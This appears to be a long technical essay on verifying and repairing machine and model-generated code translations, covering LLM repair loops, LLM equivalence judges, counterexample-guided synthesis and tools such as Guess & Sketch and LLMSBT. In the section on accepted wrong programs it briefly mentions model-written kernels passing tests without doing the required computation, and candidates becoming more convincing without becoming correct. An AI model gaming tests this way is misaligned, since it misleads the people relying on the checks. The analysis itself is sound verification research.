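Liu and colleagues noticed that their model's success on nearly 15% of test problems changed sharply between two late stages of training. When it failed, it had usually made a small mistake in a nearly correct answer. They had a larger model compare correct and faulty solutions and write a report on each error, with instructions for fixing it. They checked each report by testing whether the larger model could follow it to repair the code. They then had that model plant similar errors in correct code from public projects, producing 1,406 examples of faulty code with repair hints.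 Training on these examples raised the success rate from 73.9% to 81.9% on one set of problems and from 62.0% to 68.0% on another.

Many of the errors studied in *CraftRTL* needed changes to only a few lines, and 10.2% of them involved shifts, as in version A. Without the reports, the larger model could fix only 13% of the errors, which suggests that diagnosing a fault is much harder than editing the code afterwards, at least for that model. The same may well be true of people, but the paper provides no evidence about them.

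### What an inspector's approval guarantees

An inspector's approval is a judgement with an error rate that is usually unknown. The property checked is what the inspector believed the function was meant to do. The inputs covered are those the inspector considered, and someone can read every line of version B while considering only positive numbers. The assumptions include that the inspector remembers the manual correctly and that any decompiler used is accurate. The checker is a person, who might judge the same code differently next week.

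Two inspectors working separately allow a rough estimate of what remains. Suppose one finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The second inspector found 12 of the first one's 20, or 60%. If that rate holds for all the faults, then 15 is 60% of the total, which gives

20 × 15 / 12 = 25.

Together they found 23, so about two are left. But this estimate assumes that the faults are equally easy to find and that the inspectors don't share blind spots. In Version B, for example, if both inspectors believe that a shift is enough to divide a signed number, both will miss the bug and the estimate won't include it.

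An inspector can do better by writing an argument that covers every case, like the earlier proof for division by 4. Other people can then check each step instead of relying on the inspector's word. Few reviews of ordinary code include such an argument.

### What people can do that a solver can't

People can notice when code works as written but not as intended. If a programmer typed 4 but meant 5, a solver that compares a translation with its source won't detect the mistake, but a person who knows that the function should split a bill among five people will. Meta's engineers relied on this kind of knowledge when they recognised a typo in a test or a setting that was still in use.

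People can also write fixes that an automatic search doesn't consider. A solver that may change only the constants can repair version A by replacing 1 with 2, but it can't repair version B, because no shift distance makes up for the missing addition. Someone can widen the search, but they have to decide how, and a wider search takes longer. LLMSBT, a model-based translator for compiled programs, includes 68 rules written by hand.

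Inspectors could read a specification instead of the assembly, which is often a much shorter task. For `quarter`, they would decide whether `x / 4` is what the program needs, including for negative numbers. Specifications can also be wrong or incomplete, and the detection rates above don't measure how often readers notice.

Ruling on a counterexample is a still narrower task, because the person only has to judge a fault that a tool has already found. The tool reports that for x = −1 the source returns 0 and the translation returns −1, and a person decides whether this matters, as people do in the verification project R2C2. The mishandled infinities in Shah and Shrestha's audit raise the same sort of question. For version B, the person could reasonably decide that the difference doesn't matter because x is a number of items and is never negative. The code can then stay as it is, but "x is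 not negative" becomes an assumption of the guarantee, and every program that calls the function has to respect it.

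## Can a reasoning model repair the code and judge the result?

A language model can take over both of the inspector's jobs, writing the fix and deciding whether the code is now correct. The second job requires much more trust. A bad fix only wastes time if a reliable checker examines it, but if the model's own approval is the final check, any bug it misses stays in the finished program.

### The repair loop

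Systems that repair code with a model mostly follow the same steps:

1. The model writes a candidate.
2. A checker (a compiler, a test suite, a solver or another model) accepts or rejects it.
3. After a rejection, the system adds the checker's message to the next prompt, and the model revises the code.
4. The loop ends when the checker accepts a candidate or the model has used up its attempts, often five.

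The message can be more or less detailed. For version B, it could state only that the translation is wrong, that it differs from the source, or that for x = −1 the source returns 0 and the translation returns −1. Only the last version suggests that the problem involves negative numbers. Solvers that fill in missing constants can use the same kind of loop without a language model. This is called counterexample-guided synthesis.

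*Specification-Guided Repair of Arithmetic Errors in Dafny Programs using LLMs* (Wu, Mendes and Abreu, 2025) uses a model only to repair the code and leaves judging the result to a verifier. In Dafny, the programmer writes a specification beside the code, and the verifier tries to prove that the code meets it. The repair tool marks suspicious lines, asks a model for a replacement up to three times per line, and keeps only those the verifier can prove correct. In one example, an absolute value function returned `x*1` for negative x. Llama 3 suggested `-x`, and the verifier accepted it.

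GPT-4o mini, a weak model by current standards, had a repair rate of 74.18% this way. When the model failed, the tool returned nothing, which is much better than returning a wrong fix. The experiment assumed that each program had a single arithmetic bug and a correct specification. Dafny is a high-level language, so the success rate may not carry over to assembly, but the division of labour would.

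### Does better feedback lead to better repairs?

Much of the evidence on feedback comes from loop invariants, which proofs about loops usually need. An invariant is a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every round. For a loop that counts x from 0 up to 10, one invariant is 0 ≤ x ≤ 10. Let P be what holds before the loop, B the condition for going round again, and Q what should hold at the end. A useful invariant I has to pass three checks:

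- P implies I.
- If I and B hold, I still holds after one more round.
- If I holds and B does not, Q holds.

Z3, a solver that either finds values satisfying a formula or proves that none exist, can run all three checks. When a check fails, Z3 returns values that cause the failure.

Early results were poor. Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025), in *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, collected 420 wrong invariants, two for each of 210 problems, and asked models to repair them. GPT-4o repaired 6% and Mistral-Large 4% when the prompt named the failed check, and 16% and 7% when it also included the values that broke the check. Some successful repairs only removed a stray word, such as "code", from the start of the formula.

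Reasoning models did far better in a similar experiment. In *Loop Invariant Generation*, Bharti, Kumar and colleagues (2025) gave three OpenAI models 133 C programs with one loop each. The models had up to five attempts at each program, with counterexamples from Z3 as feedback. All three solved all 133, while the best earlier system, built on GPT-4, had solved 107. The largest model, o1, solved every program on its first attempt, so it needed no feedback. The smaller o3-mini solved 95 on its first attempt, 28 on its second, 8 on its third and 2 on its fourth.

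In one task, the proposed invariant was sn = i − 1. Z3 returned the counterexample i = 0, size = −2 and sn = −1. These values satisfy the invariant and the loop's exit condition, but the task requires sn to be 0. The model then added bounds on i that exclude these values.

The two studies used different problems, so better reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Bharti and colleagues also do not report a run without counterexamples, and o3-mini might have solved some of the remaining 38 tasks on a second try without them. Their checks treat variables as whole numbers of unlimited size, so an invariant that passes could still fail on a processor, where numbers wrap around.

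In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer 65 questions about what a dialysis machine must do in a given state. The model could revise each answer up to five times, and they varied only the feedback it received.

| Message after a rejected answer | Correct in the end | Rejected answers repaired |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 55.4% | 12.1% |
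| A general rejection | 58.5% | 10.0% |
| The violated requirements | 80.0% | 59.4% |
| The violated requirements and a counterexample from Z3 | 98.5% | 97.1% |

Giving the model the counterexample raised its score by 18.5 percentage points, or 12 of the 65 questions. The gain would probably be smaller for code. In these questions, the counterexample is a machine state that meets every requirement. If the machine must stop its pump, the pump is stopped in that state, so the model can almost copy the answer. A counterexample for version B shows that −1 should give 0, but the model still has to work out which instructions to change.

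A model can also gather its own feedback. In *InspectCoder*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let a model use a debugger to pause a Python program, look at its variables and try out changes before writing a patch. They tested it on 607 bugs in practical programs and 151 in competition problems, all in model-written code. With at most five patches per bug, it fixed 67.87% of the bugs in practical programs and 12.58% (19 bugs) of those in competition problems. The best competing method, which logs the variables automatically, fixed 64.58% and 7.95% (12 bugs).

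A much simpler change, asking the model to explain the code line by line before patching it, made a larger difference. With it, the model fixed 57.00% of the 607 practical bugs, compared with 8.73% by plain retrying. Giving the model a debugger without software to track the debugger's state lowered the fix rate to 25.70%, from 58.86% with no debugger.

A patch counted as a fix if it passed the tests. Wang and colleagues checked 43 of the accepted patches by hand and found them all correct. By the 3/n rule given earlier, up to about 7% of accepted patches could still be wrong.

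### Repairing low-level code

None of these experiments used low-level code, for which there is less evidence. *QiMeng-NeuComBack* (2025) evaluates models on translating compiler intermediate code to x86-64 assembly. For each of 151 programs, models had one initial attempt and up to two rounds of debugging, and tests checked each attempt. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 did much better than GPT-4o.

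The translator in *No More Translation at Runtime* uses stronger feedback. The model first explains the x86-64 code and then translates it. A tool called angr runs both the original and the translation on symbols instead of numbers to get formulas for their results, and the solver Z3 compares the formulas. If they differ, the system sends the output of this check back to the model, which revises the translation for another check.

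Models can plan a program correctly and still fail to write it in an unfamiliar instruction set. In *ISA-Bench* (2026), this happened often when 14 models wrote programs for several instruction sets, including those of two programming games. One model, given five attempts to draw a rectangle on a small grid, used up its output limit while reasoning and never wrote an answer, so the grader tried to run its reasoning as assembly. The benchmark used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to score plans and implementations, and in one comparison their scores differed on which group had the wider gap between planning and implementation.

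### Can a model judge equivalence?

A model that judges translations can reject a correct one, which wastes work, or accept a wrong one, which leaves a bug in the program. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between these mistakes.

*EquiBench* (Wei et al., 2025) tested 17 models on whether pairs of programs were equivalent. On x86-64 pairs, which averaged 14 lines, the best model, o3-mini, rejected 99.5% of the inequivalent pairs but accepted only 69.5% of the equivalent ones. On programs in CUDA, Nvidia's language for GPUs, the figures were 90.5% and 27.5%.

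The inequivalent pairs were easy, so these results may overstate how reliably the judge catches bugs. In the x86-64 pairs, automatically generated tests had already exposed the difference, and the CUDA pairs came from entirely different programs. Wei and colleagues then tried a subtler change. They took an equivalent CUDA pair that o3-mini had judged correctly and deleted an instruction that makes threads wait for each other, at two places in turn. o3-mini accepted the faulty code both times. After a hint about the missing instruction, it explained both faults correctly.

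Newer models are more accurate, at least on high-level code. In *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-235B judged 99.69% of 4,500 Python pairs correctly, though the altered programs had fairly blatant changes, such as swapping plus and minus. Mistral-Small-24B gave the right verdict on 94.71% of pairs but identified the responsible change in only 54.44% of cases. This matters in a repair loop because the judge's explanation becomes the next prompt.

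Reasoning models still have trouble with long programs. *CodeWalk* (2026) chains several pairs into two longer programs. With ten pairs, GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 72.3% and Kimi-K3's from 95.3% to 73.3%. Both rejected nearly all inequivalent programs but accepted only about half of the equivalent ones.

Programs that people wrote independently are harder to compare. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) used solutions to programming contests. When both programs were in the same language, o4-mini wrongly judged 17% of the inequivalent pairs equivalent in C++, 11% in Java and 7% in Python. The rate rose from 5.5% on the easiest problems to 33.3% on the hardest. The model also made this error more often when the two programs had similar structure, which is a bad sign for translation because a faulty translation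 usually looks a lot like a correct one.

The best result for models as judges comes from *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026), in which Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly classified 225 of 226 bugs from refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). With a sample of this size, the true error rate could still be about 2%, and refactoring bugs may be unlike those in assembly. Skill in judging one kind of code also may not transfer to another. *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that training a judge on Haskell, a high-level language, brought little or no improvement on the low-level pairs in *EquiBench*.

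A judge also needs to be told which definition of correctness applies. In Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), three leading models translated a C function that returns n + 1 into Python. None mentioned that the two versions differ when n is the largest C integer, where adding 1 is undefined behaviour in C but gives a larger number in Python. Trail of Bits counts this as a change of meaning. Under refinement, however, the Python version is correct, because C allows any behaviour in that case.

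### How many wrong programs get through?

Suppose a fraction w of candidates is wrong, and the judge accepts a fraction a of the wrong ones and r of the right ones. The share of accepted programs that are wrong is

wa / (wa + (1 − w)r).

If 20% of candidate programs are wrong, and the judge passes 10% of the wrong ones and 95% of the right ones, then the share of accepted programs that are wrong is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.76), or about 2.6%. This is a useful reduction from 20%, but one accepted program in 39 is still wrong.

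The share of accepted programs that are wrong depends heavily on how many of the candidates are wrong. About 85% of the optimised BringupBench translations failed their tests. At that rate, about 37% of the programs the same judge accepted would be wrong. The judge is also less accurate on harder problems. On the hardest ones, Sun and colleagues found that o4-mini accepted 33.3% of wrong pairs and 54.2% of right ones. With those acceptance rates, 13% of accepted programs would be wrong even if only 20% of candidates were.

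Repair loops add another problem, because they keep trying until the judge accepts something. If every candidate is wrong and the judge passes each with probability 10%, the chance that it accepts at least one in five independent tries is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

Real attempts aren't independent, because the model revises its code to meet the judge's objections. Later candidates may become more convincing without becoming more correct, much as some kernels passed their tests without doing the required computation. Asking the judge again about the same code can also change the verdict. In Sun and colleagues' study, o4-mini's answers varied between runs in 18% of 900 cases.

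A second judge helps less than it would if the two judges' errors were independent. Two independent judges that each pass 10% of wrong programs would together pass only 1%. Sun and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash on 81 pairs that o4-mini had repeatedly misjudged, and both models got the same 24 wrong (30%). Of the 81 pairs, 17 turned out to have faulty labels. Even if all 17 were among those 24, the two models would still share 7 errors on the other 64 pairs, or 11%.

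A sound checker never accepts a wrong program, so a is zero. The share of wrong programs among those accepted is also zero, however bad the candidates are and however many times the model tries. If every candidate is wrong, the loop ends without an answer. This guarantee covers only the property that the checker examines, but it doesn't depend on trusting the model. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) applies the same idea to judging by requiring GPT-6.1-Sol, Opus-5.5 and three other models to write equivalence proofs, which a verifier checks.

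### Bugs that nobody has specified

A sound checker can check only properties that someone has written down, but a model, like a human inspector, can also notice problems that no specification covers. The Monad Foundation's *Monad Bugfinder* describes how a month of AI-assisted bug hunting in the Monad blockchain's software produced several good findings.

Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* gives a more mixed account of the same software. The company proves parts of Monad correct with Rocq, a proof assistant in which a small core program checks every proof step. It also tested whether models could find bugs it already knew about.

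One of these bugs was in a C++ function that stops transactions from spending money that an account needs for fees. Monad processes transactions in parallel, using balances that may turn out to be outdated, and the function failed to record which balance it had relied on. The bug had crashed a node on a test network. In June 2026, Category Labs repeatedly gave Claude Opus 4.8 the code and the design document, but it didn't find the bug, and the only C++ bug it reported wasn't real.

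The company then gave the model a formal specification of the function and asked for a proof sketch. The model missed the bug again and produced a bogus proof. When the company asked it in the same conversation to look for a counterexample, it found the bug. The specification and the search for a counterexample seem to have helped, but asking for a counterexample may also have hinted that there was one. Category Labs doesn't report asking the same question about a correct function, which would show how often the model reports a bug that isn't there.

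Only a proof about the code itself revealed another bug. A function was written to read 64 bytes starting from a pointer to a 32-byte array, continuing into the next array. The arrays are adjacent in memory, but C++ doesn't allow a program to read past the end of one into the other, so the behaviour is undefined. Category Labs shows the danger with a small program in which a loop overwrites 123 with 0 in a neighbouring array. After GCC optimised the program, its function still returned 123, although the memory contained 0. Opus 4.8 missed the original bug even when asked to look for undefined behaviour in the file containing it, though it found a real bug in an unrelated function.

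Plain review did better in other trials. When Opus 4.8 read an early design document, it missed the bug that Category Labs had in mind but found another, perhaps subtler one. Opus 4.6 noticed a different design bug only after attempting a proof, while GPT-5.4 and, later, Opus 4.8 found it by reading the document. Category Labs considers its sample too small for firm conclusions and can't rule out that the newer models had seen earlier discussions of that bug in training.

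Its current practice is to write the specification, ask a model for counterexamples, fix the design, ask again, and only then attempt a proof, because agents can spend days trying to prove something false. This is a good use of an unreliable judge because anyone can check a proposed counterexample by working through the case or running the code. But a model's failure to find one is weak evidence that the code is correct.

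## How does a symbolic solver correct a translation, and what has it then proved?

If a symbolic solver such as Z3 searches for an input on which two pieces of code differ and reports that none exists, it has proved them equivalent, provided that its formulas describe the code correctly. A model's failure to find such an input proves little. A solver can also search for the repair itself, but something else must first identify which parts of the code it may change.

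Guess & Sketch, a translator by Lee and colleagues, uses a solver in both ways. A language model translates assembly between 64-bit Arm and RISC-V, and the system replaces the parts of the translation that were probably guesses with gaps. The solver then tries to fill the gaps so that each fragment containing them does the same thing as the matching fragment of the source.

### Sketches and holes

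A program with gaps is a sketch, and the gaps are holes. The programmer (or here the model) supplies the overall structure, and the solver supplies the missing details, usually numbers. Let P be the source program, D its set of inputs, and S(h, d) the result of the sketch on input d with the values h in its holes. The solver has to find an h such that

for all d in D, S(h, d) = P(d).

Solvers can also write short programs from scratch, but the number of possible programs grows exponentially with program length. Lee and colleagues cite a limit of about six lines of assembly for this approach, while the programs in their three test collections average 96, 159 and 484 lines. When a model has already written most of the code, the solver only has to find a few numbers.

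In one example, the Arm code puts 28,123 into a register. The model's RISC-V translation loads 12,288 and subtracts 57, which gives 12,231 instead. When both numbers in the translation were replaced with holes, the solver filled them with 26,094 and 2,029, which add up to 28,123. Many other pairs would also work, and the solver may return any of them.

### Counterexample-guided synthesis

The formula above is hard to solve directly because h has to work for every input at once. Counterexample-guided synthesis splits the problem into two easier questions and alternates between them:

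1. Which values for the holes give the right result on the inputs collected so far?
2. Is there any input on which these values give a wrong result?

If the solver finds an input for which the values fail, it adds that input to the collection and searches for new values. If no such input exists, the values are correct for all inputs. If no values work for every input in the collection, the sketch can't be repaired.

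The correct x86 code for `quarter` adds 3 to negative numbers and then shifts right by 2. Version B lacks the addition. In this example, a hole replaces the 2 in both versions, and the collection starts with the single input 0.

| Inputs collected | Shift proposed | Counterexample with the addition | Counterexample without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 (returns 4 instead of 1) | 4 (returns 4 instead of 1) |
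| 0, 4 | 2 | None, so the search succeeds | −1 (returns −1 instead of 0) |
| 0, 4, −1 | None fits | | The search fails |

Shifting 0 by any distance gives 0, so the first input doesn't determine the distance, and the solver might pick 0. The next input, 4, requires a shift by 2, because no other shift turns 4 into 1. With the addition in place, no further counterexample exists, so the solver has found the repair and proved it correct.

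The solver could have found a different counterexample first. For x = 1, a shift by 0 returns 1 instead of 0, which rules out a shift by 0 but allows a shift by 1, which is version A. An input such as 8 would rule out version A in the next round. Each counterexample eliminates at least the latest proposal, and this x86 instruction can shift by only 32 distances (0 to 31), so the search must end within 32 rounds.

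Without the addition, −1 is a counterexample to every proposed shift distance, because it stays −1 however far the code shifts it. The solver has proved that no shift distance can repair version B. A person or a model could use this result to conclude that the fault lies elsewhere, but Guess & Sketch doesn't pass it on. When the solver finds no solution, the system keeps the model's original text, so the wrong division stays in the program.

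### How Guess & Sketch decides where to put the holes

The language model has 400 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Lee and colleagues trained it on 307,916 pairs of Arm and RISC-V files, which they made by compiling the same C code for both processors. It translates one function at a time, and the system joins the results. For each translated function, the system then works through these steps:

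1. It matches each fragment of the translation with a fragment of the source.
2. It marks the tokens that are likely to be wrong.
3. It replaces the marked tokens with holes.
4. It gives the solver the sketch, with the matching source fragment as the specification.
5. It inserts the solver's answer, or keeps the original text if there is none.

To match fragments of the translation to fragments of the source, the system uses the model's attention weights, which roughly measure how much each source token contributed to each output token. It averages the weights at one layer into a table with a row for each output token and a column for each source token. Each pair of fragments corresponds to a rectangle in this table. For a given translation fragment, the system picks the source fragment whose rectangle has the largest weights overall.

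The system marks a token if the model gave it a probability below 0.9. For example, if the model writes the shift distance in version A as 1 with probability 0.6, with some of the remaining probability on 2, the 1 becomes a hole. The system also marks a token if the token, or the source fragment it came from, refers to something outside the fragment, such as a number stored elsewhere in memory. Lee and colleagues added this rule because the model often gives such references a very high probability even when they are wrong.

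Using token probabilities to locate faults takes little extra computation, since the model already produces them. But they can only mark tokens that are present, and version B's fault is a missing instruction. If the model gave the shift a low probability at that point, the system may put a hole in the shift, and the search fails as in the table. If the probability was high, the system never sends the fragment to the solver.

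The solver also accepts only simple fragments, which Lee and colleagues call pure basic blocks. Such a block has one entry, one exit and no branches, and it doesn't access memory or the stack. Its inputs are the registers it reads before writing to them, and its outputs are the values it leaves in registers at the end. The code for x/4 qualifies if x is already in a register.

For tokens marked as low-probability, the system translates both fragments into Rosette, a language for program synthesis and verification that uses Z3. A handwritten table gives the meaning of each instruction. For example, Arm's `asr` and RISC-V's `srai` both become a right shift that copies the sign bit.

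A separate, purpose-built solver handles references to memory. In one program, the Arm code loads the number 5.0 directly into a register and raises another number to that power. The RISC-V translation has to load 5.0 from memory, but the model never wrote a memory entry for it and used the label of a piece of text instead. The program would have read the characters of a print instruction as a number. The solver first looks for an existing entry with the right bits. In this case there was none, so it created a new label holding the two halves of 5.0's binary form, written as the integers 0 and 1,075,052,544, and changed the reference to use that label.

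### How much the solver improved the translations

The researchers ran the translations in QEMU and compared their output with that of the source programs. The test collections contain solutions to Project Euler's mathematical puzzles, programs from the Benchmarks Game speed contest, and basic Unix commands. All the test programs were unoptimised (-O0). The table shows how many the model translated correctly on its own and with the solver.

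| Collection | Programs | RISC-V to Arm | Arm to RISC-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Euler | 45 | 31 → 36 | 30 → 34 |
| Benchmarks Game | 16 | 1 → 3 | 1 → 4 |
| Unix commands | 11 | 4 → 9 | 9 → 9 |

On Project Euler, the success rate rose from 68.9% to 80% in one direction and from 66.7% to 75.6% in the other. Across all three collections, the solver raised the number of correct translations from 76 to 95 out of 144. Results were similar on a further 82 Project Euler solutions, which were longer, with increases from 28 to 34 and from 31 to 42.

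A program counts as correct if any of up to 100 candidates produces the right output. The sample counts suggest that lucky candidates rarely passed, even with so many attempts allowed. For Arm to RISC-V, Lee and colleagues report an average of 34.3 samples per Project Euler program without the solver and 25.3 with it. Programs that never succeeded count as 100 samples each and contribute 33.3 and 24.4 to these averages, so the programs that succeeded needed between one and two samples on average. The drop in samples therefore mostly reflects the higher success rate.

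The Project Euler programs take no input, so a single run covers everything each program can do. It doesn't test the functions inside on every input they could take. A program that calls `quarter` only on positive numbers prints the right answer with version B, and anyone who later copies the function into other software also copies the bug.

### Why logic and memory errors remained

Lee and colleagues sorted the Project Euler failures by the first obstacle that each program met, in both directions together.

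| First obstacle | Model alone | With the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Program too long | 6 | 6 |
| Invalid instruction | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong reference | 11 | 1 |
| Copying error | 1 | 1 |
| Logic or register error | 3 | 3 |
| Memory error | 2 | 2 |
| Arithmetic error | 2 | 3 |
| None (correct) | 61 | 70 |

Ten programs no longer had reference errors. Nine of them became correct, and the tenth was presumably then counted in the arithmetic row, because fixing the reference exposed another mistake. No other type of error became less common.

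The improvement on Project Euler thus came mainly from the solver for references, which looks up a value or stores a new one. Rosette may have fixed second errors in some of the nine programs, and Lee and colleagues write that the system corrects arithmetic in many fragments, but one remaining error is enough to make a program fail. Their test of other probability thresholds also suggests that the solver for references mattered most. The system corrected the same number of programs at thresholds of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, though it took 2.2 times as long at 0.95 as at 0.8. The threshold affects which fragments go to Rosette but does not affect the rule about references.

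Logic and memory errors survived largely because the solver can't analyze the code that contains them. One Arm program chooses the larger of two numbers with `csel`, an instruction that selects between two registers without a branch. The RISC-V compiler's version and the model's translation both use a branch instead, but the translation compares the numbers in the opposite order and uses the registers inconsistently. The model had given these registers low probabilities, so the system located the fault correctly. However, the faulty code loads both numbers from the stack and ends in a branch, and a pure basic block can contain neither, so no fragment that the solver accepts includes the whole comparison.

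The solver could handle memory if its formulas described every memory cell the code might read or write, but such formulas are much harder to solve. Lee and colleagues list reasoning about the stack as future work.

Arithmetic errors suit a solver better, but their causes can be indirect. To divide by 30, the Arm compiler multiplies by 2,290,649,225, keeps the upper half of the product, and corrects it with an addition, two shifts and a subtraction. The RISC-V compiler loads 30 and divides. A model translating from Arm to RISC-V therefore has to recover 30 from a constant that doesn't resemble it. If it writes the right instructions but gives the wrong divisor with low confidence, the solver can find the 30.

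### What the solver has proved

For a fragment that Rosette has repaired, the guarantee has these four parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Property | The fragment leaves the same values in its output registers as the matching source fragment |
| Inputs | All 16-bit values of the input registers |
| Assumptions | The system matched the right fragments and registers, and the table of instructions is correct |
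| Checker | Rosette and Z3 |

The 16-bit limit matters most for large numbers. Lee and colleagues say the limit is consistent with the register sizes of the two processors, but their compilers produce code for 64-bit registers. Suppose a translation of `quarter` keeps only the lowest 16 bits of x, extends them with copies of the sign bit, and then divides correctly. On Arm, one wrong letter could cause this, because `sxth` extends a 16-bit number and `sxtw` a 32-bit one. The code is correct for every 16-bit input, but for x = 65,536, whose lowest 16 bits are all zero, it returns 0 instead of 16,384. It is correct for only one in 65,536 of all 32-bit inputs.

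A proof for 16-bit inputs would miss this bug, but a random test over the whole 32-bit range would almost certainly expose it. The two methods complement each other here because the solver covers every small number and the tests sample the large ones.

Some gaps are less obvious. A common way to divide a non-negative number by 3 is to multiply it by 43,691 and shift right by 17. This works for every number up to 131,071, but for 131,072 it gives 43,691 instead of 43,690. If a sketch has a hole for the multiplier and the solver checks only 16-bit inputs, 43,691 is a valid answer and the proof is correct. The error affects only some of the larger inputs, so tests are less likely to find it than in the previous example.

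The proof is also useful only if each piece of the translation is matched with the right source code. Suppose a program computes both x/2 and x/4, and the attention weights link the translation of x/4 with the source code for x/2. If the translation is correct but the model had low confidence in its shift distance, the solver will change that distance from 2 to 1. The result is version A, with a valid proof that it is equivalent to the wrong specification.

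Lee and colleagues argue that their system can't do worse than the model alone, because it falls back on the original text when the solver finds no solution. In this example the solver finds one, so the fallback doesn't apply. Instead, the system protects the program by testing the whole translation before each repair and returning it unchanged if it passes. How well this works depends on how thorough the tests are.

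Even the table of instructions may contain mistakes. The excerpt that Lee and colleagues print has a single entry for additions, `f?add`, which it translates as integer addition. In the usual notation for text patterns, the question mark makes the f optional, so the entry would also cover floating-point addition (`fadd`). Changing the order of additions can change a floating-point sum, but not an integer one. With 10¹⁶, −10¹⁶ and 1, adding from left to right gives 1, while adding the last two numbers first gives 0. A solver that followed the entry literally would treat the two orders as equivalent.

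The guarantee does not cover fragments that the system never marked, fragments that the solver cannot handle, or fragments for which the search failed. Lee and colleagues have no formal proof for whole programs. Verifying a whole program from its verified fragments requires a further argument about how the fragments fit together.

### Repairing types instead of behaviour

A solver can also repair code without checking what it computes. *Synthetic Programming Elicitation for Text-to-Code* (Mora, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to get models to write UCLID5, a language for describing systems and checking their properties. Only a few hundred examples of UCLID5 code exist, and in 660 attempts without special help, two GPT models wrote no programs that the language's tools could read. The researchers therefore ask the model for a restricted form of Python, repair the result, and translate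 it into UCLID5 automatically.

The repair uses MaxSMT, a variant of the kind of problem Z3 normally solves. Each condition is either hard, meaning it must hold, or soft, meaning it can be violated but has a weight. The solver looks for a solution that satisfies all the hard conditions and maximizes the total weight of the soft conditions satisfied.

Suppose a program declares x as a 32-bit value and then sets it to the integer 0. UCLID5 treats these as different types, so the program is invalid. The declaration gives the condition "x is a 32-bit value" and the assignment gives "x is an integer". They can't both hold, so the solver drops one, and the system puts a hole in the corresponding part of the program. If the hole replaces the declared type, the remaining condition requires x to be an integer, so the system fills the hole with that type. When the solver can't determine what belongs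 in a hole, the system asks the language model to fill it, for up to five rounds in total.

With this method, 24 programs for 33 textbook exercises passed the UCLID5 compiler's checks using GPT-4 Turbo, and 28 passed using GPT-3.5 Turbo. No other method produced more than four passing programs, and letting the models revise their own code using the compiler's error messages produced none. The solver took 0.9 seconds on average with GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 7.2 seconds for the model.

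Valid code often did the wrong thing. One of the researchers rated the 52 valid programs by hand and found 20 fully correct, 13 with minor errors, and 19 with larger ones. The solver could not detect these errors because the tasks were in English and it had no exact specification to compare the programs with. This kind of repair would leave versions A and B of `quarter` unchanged, since every value in them has the right type.

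Mora and colleagues illustrate the problem with a traffic light that should turn yellow after a pedestrian arrives. The generated model passes all the compiler's checks, but it declares the pedestrian variable as part of the traffic light instead of as an outside input. The variable starts as false and nothing changes it, so no pedestrian can arrive.

The printed code seems to contain a worse error that the researchers don't mention. While the light is red, each step sets the counter to 0 and then checks whether it has reached 60. If the statements run in order, the counter never reaches 60 and the light stays red forever. They describe the program as correct apart from a few minor errors.

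### Later systems

Heakl and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Guess & Sketch, relied on tests instead of a solver in their later translator. Other projects have kept some form of symbolic repair. *BatFix Repairing language model based transpilation* describes a tool that applies program repair and synthesis to a model's translations between programming languages, using the original program as one of its inputs. In the x86-64 to Arm translator from the previous section, the solver only compares the two programs, and the model makes the revisions.

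*QiMeng-Xpiler* (Dong, Wen and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurement of what a solver adds. The system translates machine-learning programs between the languages of four kinds of processor. GPT-4 makes the translation in small steps, such as splitting a loop or moving data to a different kind of memory, and the system runs unit tests after each step. If a test fails, the system narrows down the fault by comparing intermediate values printed from the old and new versions. It then turns the faulty piece into a sketch, and the solver Z3 fills in the loop limits, array positions and instruction parameters.

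Models often get these numbers wrong. In one translation, GPT-4 gave an instruction a length of 1,024 when the data had 2,309 elements. Splitting a loop can lead to similar mistakes. A loop over 2,309 elements in groups of four needs 578 rounds, with a bounds check in the last one, and a program that stops after 577 misses the final element. A solver can find the right limit by requiring the new loop to visit exactly the same positions as the old one.

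The researchers tested 21 common operations in eight sizes each, for 168 cases. The table shows how many translations from CUDA passed their tests.

| Target language | Without the solver | Model debugs its own code | With the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| BANG C (Cambricon processors) | 54.2% | 54.8% | 91.7% |
| C with VNNI (Intel processors) | 58.3% | 58.9% | 95.2% |
| HIP (AMD graphics processors) | 98.2% | 98.2% | 100% |

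For BANG C, GPT-4's own debugging fixed one additional case, while the solver fixed 63. A current model would probably debug its code much better. The solver's large effect also depends on the type of fault, since loop limits and array positions are easy to express as formulas. For HIP, there was little to repair because it is so similar to CUDA.

Dong and colleagues say their method has a correctness guarantee, but in their experiments they count a translation as correct if it passes a set of unit tests. The solver works only on the faulty piece. They consider it infeasible to encode the different ways these processors run operations in parallel for an SMT solver such as Z3, so the solver's formulas leave out much of what makes such programs hard to write. With the solver, all 168 BANG C translations compiled, but 14 still gave wrong results.

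Their way of locating faults avoids one weakness of Guess & Sketch, because a failing test reveals an error even if the model was completely confident. But it makes the solver depend on the tests. If the tests of version B include no negative numbers, the system finds nothing to repair, and the solver never runs.

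## Do verified fragments add up to a correct program?

Dong and colleagues' solver repairs only the piece of code that failed a test, so tests are the only evidence that the rest of the program is correct. *No More Translation at Runtime* presents LLMSBT, which translates compiled x86-64 programs to run on 64-bit Arm. It has a solver check every translated piece and then joins the checked pieces. It also combines all three ways of correcting code: a language model writes the translations, a solver checks them, and a person writes those that the model can't get right.

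### From a compiled program to snippets

LLMSBT works through these steps:

1. A disassembler, RetroWrite, turns the program's bytes back into assembly and replaces addresses with labels, so that the code can move to new places in memory.
2. The system cuts the assembly into short snippets.
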